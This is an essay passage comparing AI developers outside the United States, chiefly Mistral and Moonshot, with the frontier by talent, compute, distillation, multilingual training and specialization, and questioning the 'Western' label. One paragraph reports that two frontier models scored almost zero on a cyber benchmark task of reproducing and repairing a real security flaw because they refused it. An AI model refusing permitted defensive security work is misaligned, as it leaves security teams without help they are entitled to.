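Skilled people are scarce, but these countries have some of the best. Aidan Gomez and Llion Jones were among the eight people who wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Both later co-founded companies outside the United States, Gomez at Cohere and Jones at Sakana. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, had worked on the first Llama at Meta. But knowing how leading laboratories work in one year doesn't keep a company at the frontier in later years, perhaps because the methods change so quickly.

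The number of researchers doesn't explain why Mistral trails Moonshot either. Mistral's science team has about 300 people, while Moonshot had only about 300 employees in total when it released Kimi K3.

Moonshot's K3 came out almost three months before Mistral's Large 4 and is probably the better model overall, though annotators in Mistral's own comparison preferred Large 4's code. Access to chips doesn't obviously explain K3's lead. K3's pretraining took an estimated 1–2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which overlaps with the range for Large 4, and Mistral owns its data centres, whereas Moonshot had to rent most of its Nvidia chips abroad.

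Moonshot may have better methods or data. It may also have gained more from distillation, which could cut a developer's lag by four to six months, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute it saves. Mistral says that Large 4 has "clear lineage from inception to release", but a developer that trains from scratch, starting with random weights, can still train on text that other models wrote. Without knowing how much each company distilled, one can't tell how much of the difference comes from skill.

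Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Most of the tests behind general indices are in English or consist of code, so training on Latvian or Maltese text probably adds little to the model's score, even though it is useful to people who speak those languages. Developers in Korea, Japan and the Emirates make a similar trade-off when they concentrate on local languages.

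The choice of goal matters even more for smaller developers. Cohere sells models that companies can run privately, and its customers may care more about keeping data in-house than about research mathematics. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its field. A low score for such a developer is therefore weak evidence about what it could build if it tried to compete on general ability.

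Mistral is trying to compete, at least among open models, and its focus on cyber defence shows how specialization can also raise a model's ranking. The preview of Large 4 ranked in the top five on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on the part of the index where a model reproduces a real security flaw and then repairs it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost zero because they refused the task. The result is useful to a security team, but it doesn't mean that Large 4 is more capable than those two models.

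Mistral's next model will be a better test of whether compute is its main constraint. The 13,800 GPUs near Paris are 3.6 times as many as it used for Large 4. At twentyfold yearly growth, that increase is worth about five months of progress at the frontier. If Mistral uses all of them for one model, and that model is at least as far behind the frontier as one trained on a cluster of the old size would have been, something other than chips is holding Mistral back.

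### Whether "Western" is the right word

Google DeepMind is the hardest developer to assign to a country. Its headquarters are in London, its parent company is American, and its researchers work in both Britain and the United States. Epoch AI lists it under both countries but writes that every frontier model since 2023 "has been developed in the United States". Two of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, came from Google DeepMind. If they count as British, Britain had the top model in that data for about two weeks in spring 2025 and again at the end of that year.

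Epoch AI lists the older DeepMind models Gopher and Chinchilla under Britain alone, although Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. Gopher had the highest score of the models in Epoch AI's table for five days in December 2021, until Google released GLaM.

Google DeepMind should count as American when the question is who controls the most capable models, because Google owns it and supplies its chips and money, and as partly British when the question is where people know how to build them. Its researchers in London have helped build record-setting models with Google's resources, which suggests that Europe is held back mostly by a lack of such resources rather than of ability.

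Mistral itself prefers the broader label, calling Large 4 the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). That claim was plausible in October. Beam, a new open model from the American company Reflection AI, scored 2.9% on Cognition's private coding test FrontierCode, compared with 19.7% for Large 4. But the label is useful here only because it leaves out the Chinese models that rank higher. By Raschka's measure, Western open-weight models still trailed Chinese ones in December.

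The companies that set records are American, if Google DeepMind counts as American. The developers whose best models of 2026 were within about nine months of the frontier are American and Chinese. "Western" fits neither group, because it excludes Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai but includes Mistral and Cohere, which are further behind than all four.
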